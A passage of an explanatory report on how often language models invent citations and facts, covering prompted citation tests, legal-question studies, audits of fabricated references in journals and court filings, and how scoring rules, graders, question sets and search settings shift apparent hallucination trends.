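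But probable matches aren't always real. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a similar score on 17,443 references from four models and labeled the middle range "unresolved". They checked 35 of these by hand and found 16 fabricated, 4 real and 15 still uncertain. Their middle range was wider, from 60 to 85 points on the same scale, and they measured title similarity differently. A middling score can therefore mean a shortened title in one study and an invented paper in another, and only a manual check can show which is more common.

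### Two Haiku models and two GPT models

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest strict hallucination rate of the ten models. Under the lenient rule, it invented only slightly more references than its predecessor (1,559, up from 1,490). The rate rose mainly because the number of real references fell from 6,255 to 5,275.

The result is still surprising, because Haiku 4.5 had one of the lowest conditional hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The difference may come from what the models were asked to do. Each AA-Omniscience question is about a single fact, and models are invited to admit when they don't know it. Naser asked for at least eight papers and told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, so a model that couldn't recall eight had to break one of these instructions. Naser suggests several other explanations, including changes in training data and a lack of citation testing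 during development, but had no data to distinguish between them.

GPT-5-mini seems to have handled the conflict by listing fewer papers, giving less than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts. The gap between models can be even larger. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 supplied 152 references and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 43. Because the totals vary this much, the percentage of false references alone doesn't show how many a user would receive.

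The comparison of the GPT models has a further problem. Naser reports a hallucination rate of 74.1% when prompts asked for recent papers and 55.0% when they asked for foundational ones. The overall rate is 41.7%, which can't be an average of those two rates alone because it is lower than both. The most likely explanation is that the total includes another task, in which models chose five papers from a list in the prompt. Models should make few mistakes when they copy from a list, so these references would lower the overall rate. The 74.1% and 55.0% figures may also be wrong, because the effect size published with them is too small for a 19-point gap between groups of similar size.

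If the total includes the lists, GPT-5-mini's 11.4% is a poor measure of how well it recalls references from memory. The published design implies 606 responses of each kind per model, so a model that followed the instructions would have copied about 3,030 references from the lists. That would be 85% of GPT-5-mini's references but only 39% of GPT-4o-mini's. Most of the 406 references that GPT-5-mini got wrong under the strict rule could then have come from the roughly 500 it recalled from memory. Users still benefited from getting far fewer false references, but the reduction may have come more from the model offering fewer references from memory than from recalling them more accurately.

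Other evidence supports the finding that models have more trouble with recent papers. When Zhao and colleagues asked for references from a recent period only, typically five years, the share that the software could confirm fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Almost all the references carried dates within the period, but the models couldn't supply enough real papers to fit it, so checking the format alone would have missed the problem.

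Naser also found no fabricated references in 3,030 control responses, but the models had followed an instruction not to cite anything. The result doesn't show what they would do without any instruction about references, so it doesn't establish Naser's conclusion that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them.

Repeating a request may help users find invented references. Titles that a model gave in only one of three attempts matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it repeated. The 88.9% figure may be too high, though, because a model that chooses from the same list three times is likely to pick many of the same real papers. Consistency was also a useful guide to o1-preview's accuracy on SimpleQA.

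### Court cases

Lawyers need to know both that a case exists and what the court decided. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models more than 800,000 questions about American federal court cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of court and wrote 14 kinds of question. The easiest asked which court had decided a case or who had written the majority opinion. Harder ones asked for a quotation or the central holding, or asked whether one case agreed with another.

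Nine kinds of question had answers in existing databases. For the other five, the team asked each question twice, with random variation in how the model chose its words, and counted a hallucination if GPT-4 judged the answers contradictory. This gives only a minimum rate, because two consistent answers can both be wrong. On the questions with known answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Abstentions didn't count as hallucinations, but they were rare.

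The prompts named real cases, so these figures mostly measure false statements about those cases, such as the wrong judge or outcome, rather than how often the models invented cases. Random sampling also produced many obscure cases, and the models did better on prominent ones, so a lawyer asking about well-known Supreme Court decisions would probably have seen fewer errors.

Chatbots were unreliable for checking whether a case existed. The models did best on this question, but partly because they tended to answer yes about any case, as additional tests with fake cases showed. They also often accepted false legal premises in a question and had trouble judging how certain they should be.

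Legal research companies have tried to reduce such errors by having the software retrieve documents before it answers. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) tested three such tools and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal questions fixed in advance, with people reviewing the answers. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. The remaining answers weren't necessarily hallucinations, since a tool can also decline or give an incomplete answer. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools.

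The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. Under this definition, a search tool can hallucinate by citing a real case for a rule that the case doesn't contain. Software that only confirms that the case exists would miss this error, and a lawyer would have to read the opinion to find it.

Search doesn't reliably prevent hallucinations in newer general chatbots either. On HalluHard's legal questions, search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate but not GPT-5.2-thinking's. Neither model is a dedicated legal product, so these results can't show how much the tools tested in 2024 have improved.

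## Fabricated citations found in published papers and court filings

In prompted tests, leading models now invent references much less often than in 2023. But the number of invented references in published papers rose steeply through 2025, and court decisions about fabricated citations multiplied. These trends can both be real because the counts from papers and courts also depend on how many people write with chatbots, which models they use and how carefully they check the results.

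### An audit of 111 million references

The largest audit covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network), where researchers post papers before peer review. According to preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a summary of the audit, the team looked only for references with titles that don't exist.

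Some titles have no match because the work is too obscure for the databases or because a person garbled the title, which happened long before chatbots existed. The team therefore estimated how many references had no match before language models came into wide use, and used a regression to measure the later increase. If 200 of every 10,000 references had no match before chatbots and 230 had none in 2025, the method would attribute 30 per 10,000 to hallucination. The team's actual estimate for 2025 was 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections.

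This figure is a statistical excess, so in the invented example, the method can't identify which 30 of the 230 unmatched references came from a chatbot. It also assumes that the ordinary causes of missing matches stayed about the same. If databases had become slower to add new works, for instance, some real references would count as hallucinated. But AI use is the more likely explanation for most of the increase. Subject areas on arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher hallucination rates (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of those signs. The team considers its estimate conservative.

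The increase in nonexistent references began in mid-2024 and showed no sign of leveling off by late 2025. Most of it came from papers with a few nonexistent references each, not from a small number of papers full of them. Rates were higher among authors working alone or in small teams. Researchers who cited nonexistent works had published much less than comparable colleagues before 2023, but had nearly caught up by 2025. This suggests that some of them were writing many more papers than before.

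Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had higher rates of nonexistent references, but most such references got past moderation. In PubMed Central, rates were markedly higher in the least influential tenth of journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth. In the middle range, they varied from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no clear link to a journal's influence.

### Why a second audit found so few

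In a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a far smaller number, 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers.

| | Audit of four collections | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from PubMed Central and three preprint servers | 2.5 million, all from PubMed Central |
| References | 111 million | 97.1 million checked, out of 125.6 million |
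| What counts | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | Individual references missing from four databases |
| Period of the count | 2025 | January 2023 to 18 February 2026 |
| Result | 146,932 | 4,046 |

The preprint servers account for part of the difference, but the two audits' rates also differ for PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references were fabricated. The larger audit's range of 0.11% to 0.24% for most PubMed Central journals is at least eight times as high.

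Much of that gap probably comes from how Topaz and colleagues chose the references to check. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), they included only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article. An article that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so a fabricated reference could be included only if it carried another article's number. The 28.5 million references without an identifier may well contain most of the fabricated ones.

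CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the software then compared each reference with the record for its identifier, filtered out likely false alarms, and searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the rest. If the work appeared in any of them, the software recorded a wrong identifier instead of a fabrication. About 91% of the references it labeled as fabricated were fabricated, which would be about 3,700 of the 4,046. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed.

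The smaller audit's count is therefore best read as a minimum, and the larger audit's as an estimate of the total. The smaller audit's trend is more informative than its level because its method stayed the same throughout. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In both audits, the sharpest increase began in mid-2024.

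Topaz and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of each fabrication. Possible contributors they name include changes in journal indexing and more activity by paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two researchers were the core coauthors of 11 papers from 2025 that together contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills may also use chatbots.

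Fabricated references can also spread without any new hallucination. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. In one article, 18 of 30 references were fake, and other articles had already cited some of these nonexistent works. The larger audit also found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that exist only as references in other papers. An author who copies one of them adds to the count, even if the model that generated it is no longer in use.

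### Court decisions

The best-known court case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The material is usually a fake citation but can be another kind of AI-generated argument. The database doesn't cover the larger number of fake citations that no court has addressed, and an entry doesn't necessarily mean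 that the court punished anyone.

Charlotin's database had only 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025), but he had started it just a month earlier and was still adding older decisions. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November 2026.

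In June 2026, the news agency AFP counted 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, put the worldwide total at 2,184 cases by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

The total can only grow, so the number of cases per quarter shows the trend better. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations in court filings a major problem.

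The decline may shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is about a third more than the 712 in the database at the end of 2025, so many decisions must have been added late. Decisions were still being added late in the autumn. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but the whole fourth quarter has only 117 cases, so at least 33 of the additions belonged to earlier quarters. If late additions raised the third-quarter figure by 16% and left the second-quarter figure unchanged, the two quarters would be equal.

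The barrister Matthew Lee's count of confirmed or suspected British cases was still rising, from 76 in early September 2026 (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). His list is much smaller and includes suspected cases, so it doesn't contradict the worldwide decline.

### How counts rise while models improve

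The number of fabricated references that reach print is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{count} = U \times f \times e$$

Here $U$ is the number of references people get from models for their papers, $f$ is the share the models fabricate, and $e$ is the share of those fabrications that checking misses. The figures in the table are invented.

| | $U$ | $f$ | $e$ | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
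| First year | 1 million | 20% | 5% | 10,000 |
| Later year, same checking | 10 million | 5% | 5% | 25,000 |
| Later year, less checking | 10 million | 5% | 10% | 50,000 |
| Later year, automatic checking | 10 million | 5% | 1% | 5,000 |

In the second row, models fabricate a quarter as often as before, but the count is two and a half times as high because people use them ten times as much. If checking stays the same, the count rises whenever use grows more than fourfold. In the third row, people become less careful as errors get rarer. In the last row, publishers run every reference through software before accepting a paper, as Topaz and colleagues recommend, and the count falls despite the growth in use.

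AI use in the courts has grown, though nobody knows exactly how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara County, California, with signs of AI-assisted drafting rose from almost zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The researchers calibrated their detectors with filings from before ChatGPT and filings from Charlotin's database, where fake citations had revealed AI use. Calibration mattered because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

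A count of court cases also depends on a fourth factor, $d$, the share of fabricated citations that a court notices and writes about. Suppose 5,000 filings contain fake citations one year and courts address 10% of them, which gives 500 cases. If only 4,000 filings contain fakes the next year but courts address 20%, the count rises to 800. Better detection lowers the count if it happens before filing or publication and raises it if it happens afterward. More searching by Charlotin also raises the count, since the database relies on referrals, targeted searches and automatic extraction.

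The counts also lag behind model releases. Topaz and colleagues estimate that papers are published 100 to 200 days after submission. By that estimate, papers published in early 2026 were submitted between about mid-June and early November 2025, and may have been written well before that. Preprints can appear within days, but the larger audit's data end in late 2025, so neither audit tests the models released in 2026. Court decisions also come after the filings they discuss, sometimes by months.

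### Older and cheaper models

The fabrication rate $f$ is an average over all the models people use, so a few bad models can account for most of it. Suppose 60% of references come from a new model that fabricates 1% of them, and 40% come from an older or cheaper model that fabricates 20%. The average is 8.6%, and the weaker model produces 93% of the fabrications. Improving the new model further would hardly change the total, but moving the weaker model's users to it would cut the total by almost 90%.

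People who represent themselves appear most often in the court data, and they may be the least likely to pay for a leading model. Vaquill AI counted 885 American cases involving them and 587 involving lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, notes that people who can't afford a lawyer depend on free or low-cost AI tools. Neither source shows which models the people in these cases used.

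Court records also seldom identify the model that was used. Among the 587 entries involving American lawyers, 466 describe the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Only 117 name one, and about 57 of those mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, compared with 14 for Claude. These counts don't show which product makes more errors, because a more widely used tool can appear more often even if it makes fewer. A product name such as ChatGPT also covers models several generations apart.

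The paper audits don't allow a comparison between model generations because they don't include which model wrote each fabricated reference or how many references that model supplied in total. They do show that, through late 2025, any improvement in models and checking was too small to offset the growth in use.

The court data could eventually support a more favorable conclusion. If the quarterly decline remains after late cases are added, and AI use in filings keeps growing, then $f \times e \times d$ must have fallen. Courts are unlikely to have become worse at noticing fake citations, so the explanation would probably be that models invent fewer of them or that people check more before filing. The number of cases alone can't distinguish between the two.

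## How the choice of measure changes the trend

Hallucination counts from courts and journals depend on how people use models as well as on the models. Asking every model the same questions avoids that problem, but the choice of scoring, questions, grader and settings can each make an improvement look like a decline.

### Rescoring one pair of models

Kalai and colleagues compare OpenAI's o4-mini with the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA as an example of a misleading accuracy ranking. All the other scores in the table can be calculated from the first three rows.

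| Measure | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 24% | 46% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |
| SimpleQA's F-score | 24% | 30% |
| Net score, with 1 point off per error | −51 | −4 |

The older model wins on accuracy and loses on every score that takes errors into account. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $L$, the scores per 100 questions are

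$$S_{\text{o4-mini}} = 24 - 75L, \qquad S_{\text{GPT-5-thinking-mini}} = 22 - 26L$$

The older model scores higher only if

$$24 - 75L > 22 - 26L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 2 > 49L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L < \tfrac{2}{49} \approx 0.04$$

OpenAI rounded the published shares, so the true break-even penalty could be from about 0.02 to 0.06. If the penalty is set at $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is the confidence target, a penalty of 0.04 corresponds to a target of about 4%. o4-mini is therefore the better choice only for someone who wants to see every answer with more than a 4% chance of being right.

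Despite its advantage, the newer model isn't good at this test. Its score falls below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.85 points, while the threshold for o4-mini is 0.32. If each error loses a full point, a model that abstained on every question would beat both.

The opposite conflict arises when newer systems abstain less. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims from the news. *AI Hallucination Rate 2026* (2026), a compilation of statistics by the marketing website EliteContentMarketer, gives NewsGuard's results for August 2024 and August 2025. The share of responses that repeated the falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, the share that debunked it rose from 51% to 65%, and the share with no answer fell from 31% to zero. But NewsGuard's "fail rate", which combines falsehoods with non-answers, fell from 49% to 35%.

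Both trends are real. If debunking a claim earns 1 point, the 2025 chatbots score higher than the 2024 ones only when repeating a falsehood loses less than about 0.82 points. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumor is true is probably worse off with a false answer than with none, so for that use the rise in false claims matters more.

### Summaries instead of facts from memory

Grounded tests can give a different trend from closed-book tests. The best-known grounded test is the *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which has been run since 2023 by Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. Vectara originally asked each model to summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, using only the facts in them. Some models rejected some documents, so Vectara compared all the models on the 831 that every model had summarized.

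HHEM, a detection model that Vectara also sells, then scored each summary from 0 (probably a hallucination) to 1 (consistent with the document). The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, so a summary with one unsupported word can count as much as one with several invented facts.

By August 2025, OpenAI's main models differed little on this test. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hallucination rate of 1.9% (about 16 of the 831 summaries), and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 1.4% (about 12). Anthropic's rates had fallen much further, from 17.4% for Claude 2 to 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1.

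In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. About half were complex, such as an extract from a technical manual, and some were as long as 32,000 tokens. The new prompt told models not to infer anything or use outside knowledge. Vectara also began calculating each model's rate over only the articles that model had summarized. Because a model can lower this rate by declining difficult articles, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model answered.

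The next table compares the August 2025 results with those on the new articles. The new rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is from Vectara's announcement, and the others are from a May 2026 version of the leaderboard that EliteContentMarketer reproduces.

| Model | Old documents | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 11.3% |
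| GPT-5 (high) | 1.4% | 15.1% |

GPT-5 went from the best of these four to the worst. Vectara changed the test between the two series, so joining them would make GPT-5's hallucination rate appear to have risen tenfold. The DeepSeek rows are less certain because DeepSeek has released several versions of both models. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles, but it changed the prompt and the choice of articles at the same time, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

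Many reasoning models rank low on the new leaderboard's articles. At its launch, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had hallucination rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and it missed the top 25, although it had just set a record for accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The much smaller and older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led the models Vectara highlighted. These results suggest that summarization and overall truthfulness are largely separate abilities, although Vectara's description of the original leaderboard calls summarization a good analogue for how truthful models are overall.

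HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* also scored faithfulness and factual accuracy separately. Most of the 37 models it tested were better at staying faithful to instructions and supplied material than at avoiding factual errors. The lowest-ranked model scored 64 for faithfulness but only 19 for facts, so its rank depends heavily on the weight given to each score. The school singled out reasoning models such as Claude 4 Opus as better at avoiding hallucinations, contrary to Vectara's pattern. But two other reasoning models, Step R1-V-Mini and GLM-Z1-Air, ranked 33rd and 35th.

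### True additions and automatic graders

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* compared four reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on the old documents. The reasoning model hallucinated at a higher rate in every pair, but the difference ranged from half a percentage point for a Gemini model to 13 points for Alibaba's QwQ.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to have caused R1's high rate. When Vectara added R1's written reasoning to V3's prompt, V3's rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3%. Prompting V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%.

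Vectara then chose 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged either R1's summary or V3's, but not both, and had five people review the summaries.

| Reviewers' verdict | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 46 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

A benign hallucination adds something that the document doesn't contain but that general knowledge or logic supports. For example, R1 called *Rio* an animated film, which is true but wasn't in the article. If these additions don't count, R1 and V3 have almost the same hallucination rate on this sample. The sample isn't typical, because Vectara chose cases where HHEM rated the two models differently. Still, the sample suggests that much of R1's apparent regression came from true statements that the prompt had ruled out. Such additions could matter in a contract summary, but few people would object to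 them in a summary of a film article.

The choice of automatic grader can hide this difference. HHEM matched the reviewers' judgments on 88% of R1's summaries, while a general language model asked only whether a summary contained hallucinations matched them on 14%. The general model must therefore have flagged at most about 11 of the 50 summaries, compared with the reviewers' 46, and would have made R1 look far more faithful.

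HHEM's 88% agreement with the reviewers on R1's summaries is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a grader that flagged every summary would have agreed with them on 92%. On V3's summaries, HHEM agreed with the reviewers on 70%, compared with 62% for a grader that passed every summary. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Vectara staff, developed an alternative because they saw limitations in current detectors.

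Upgrading the grader can also make new scores incomparable with old ones. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives the example of a summary that named a director and a writer for the film *Boyhood*, though the source text mentioned neither. The first version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98, and version 2.1 scored it 0.26. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary would pass under the first version and fail under version 2.1. Vectara started a new leaderboard when it adopted version 2.1.

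Another disadvantage of using general language models as graders is that their developers may update them. Vectara tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 as hallucination detectors with a prompt that another team had used. Precision (the share of flagged texts that contained a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinations the grader caught) had nearly swapped compared with that team's results. Vectara suspects that OpenAI updated the models between the two experiments, but didn't confirm it.

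Changing the grader does not always have a large effect. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience and updated three other tests in August 2026, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point. The largest change was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. Because the index averages many tests, that model's score on at least one of the updated tests must have changed by more. Changing the grading rule can matter more than changing the grader, as it did with Naser's threshold for matching citations.

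### Removing easy questions

Benchmarks also need new questions when the old ones become too easy for models. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has half as many questions as Jackson and colleagues' original. It leaves out saturated questions, which nearly all models answer correctly and which therefore no longer separate them. Most models' net scores fell, but Artificial Analysis warns that this reflects the new question set, not a decline in the models.

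Removing easy questions from a test can lower a model's accuracy considerably. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If the tester removes 30 easy questions that the model answered correctly, it has 30 right answers out of 70, and its accuracy falls from 60% to about 43%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 43% |
| Error rate | 20% | 29% |
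| Net score | 40 | 14 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 50% | 50% |

Removing easy questions that a model answered correctly makes it seem to know less and make more errors, even though its answers to the remaining questions are the same. The conditional rate doesn't change, because it is calculated only from questions the model got wrong or declined. Removing easy questions therefore affects this measure less than the others, although the rate can still change if the model got any of the removed questions wrong or declined them.

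Artificial Analysis published each model's net score on both versions, so readers can separate the effect of the new questions from that of new models. The best net score rose from 44 in September to 54 in November, which understates the improvement because the November set was harder. But Claude Fable 5.1's listed accuracy rose from 67% to 68% over the same period, which the removal of easy questions can't explain. Something else probably changed too, perhaps the model's settings.

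### The dispute over prime numbers

In 2023, three computer scientists at Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The set was badly balanced, because every number in it was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labeled 97.6% of them correctly in March and only 2.4% in June. Several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

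Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at Princeton University, offered another explanation. GPT-4 may never have been able to recognize primes, and an update may simply have changed its default answer from "yes" to "no". Suppose a model ignores the number and answers "yes" with probability $y$. Its accuracy is $y$ on primes and $1-y$ on other numbers. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would be

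$$\frac{y + (1-y)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of $y$. With $y = 0.976$ in March and $y = 0.024$ in June, a test of primes alone gives exactly the published results, while a balanced test gives 50% both times. A program that always printed "yes" would have scored 100% on the original test.

Kapoor's explanation was speculative, and the published percentages alone can't confirm it. The June version also explained its answers less, and skipping the written steps may have made its arithmetic worse. Testing both versions on 500 composite numbers would help decide between these explanations. If the March version called most of those prime as well, it could not really distinguish primes from composites, so the June version had not lost that ability.

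James Zou of Stanford, one of the three researchers, said it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general. Their experiment showed that its behavior had changed greatly in a few months, which was a problem for people who had built software on it, but it didn't show that GPT-4 had become less capable. Hallucination tests that use only unanswerable questions have the same weakness as a test that uses only prime numbers.

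### Search and reasoning effort

Access to search can change which of two models makes more errors. On biographies, OpenAI's o4-mini made far more errors than o3 when neither could search, but slightly fewer when both could. o4-mini is smaller and stores fewer facts, but that matters little when it can look them up.

Search can also reverse a trend between releases. The table shows OpenAI's results for three successive models on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The results without search are from EliteContentMarketer, and those with search are from AIgazine. Each cell gives the share of incorrect claims, then the share of responses with a major error.

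| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.7%, 16.8% | 1.1%, 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 3.2%, 12.7% | 1.5%, 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 3.1%, 10.9% | 0.8%, 5.8% |

Without search, GPT-5.1 made fewer errors than GPT-5, but with search it made more. The trend also depends on whether errors are counted by claim or by response. Without search, the share of incorrect claims hardly changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the share of responses with a major error fell by about a seventh. GPT-5.2 may have made fewer claims per response, made less serious errors, or had its errors clustered in fewer responses.

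Reasoning effort can affect the hallucination rate as much as a new release does. On Vectara's old documents, GPT-4o had a rate of 1.5%. GPT-5's rate was about the same at high effort (1.4%) but more than three times GPT-4o's at minimal effort (4.9%). More effort didn't always lower the rate. The rate for o4-mini was 6.8% at low effort, 4.6% at the default setting and 5.1% at high effort.

### Models that change or disappear

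One name can refer to different models over time. Vectara tested three successive DeepSeek models through DeepSeek's API, all under the name "deepseek-chat". V2.5 had a hallucination rate of 2.4%, V3 had 3.9%, and the March 2025 update of V3 had 8.0%. A researcher who recorded only the name would have three conflicting results for what appeared to be one model.

Developers and hosting companies also withdraw models, which makes it impossible to repeat a test. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. The hosting company withdrew four of them in July 2026, about a month after the tests. When Sarkar checked in August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone. If a provider changes a model without renaming it, the change can look just like ordinary variation between runs.

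Sarkar's ranking was also less certain than it looked. When Sarkar repeatedly resampled the prompts, the lowest-ranked model stayed last 99% of the time, but the leader kept its place only 68% of the time and the middle four kept theirs 27% to 48% of the time. Using another equally reasonable rule for combining repeated runs moved the study's main figure by 7 percentage points. The task did not involve facts, and some models completed only a few prompts, so these figures don't apply to hallucination leaderboards. But they do show why a small lead on a single run is poor evidence of progress.

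Withdrawn models are especially hard to compare with newer ones when a benchmark changes. When Vectara switched to the new articles, it left out models it believed were no longer in wide use, so those models have scores only on the old articles.

### What a claim about a trend should report

Anyone claiming that hallucination has risen or fallen should report at least the numbers of right, partly right and wrong answers, and of abstentions. Readers can then work out every score in the SimpleQA comparison and apply their own penalty for errors. For long answers, readers also need the number of claims per response and the error rate per claim and per response. For summaries, they need to know whether true statements that are not in the source count as errors, and how often each model declined to summarize.

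The tester should also name the exact version of each model, the date of the test and the version of the question set. Readers need the full prompt, especially any statement that the model may decline to answer, and the settings for search and reasoning effort. If software graded the answers, the tester should identify it and report how often people agreed with its grades on a sample of each model's answers, since a grader can be accurate for one model and inaccurate for another.

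Most important, the tester should rerun the older model under the same conditions as the newer one, and repeat the runs to show how much the results vary by chance. If the older model is no longer available, saved answers are the best substitute. Sarkar had kept 293 raw outputs and could still analyze them after half the ranked models became unavailable. A new grader can also score saved answers, but the tester can't use them to learn how the old model would have answered new questions.
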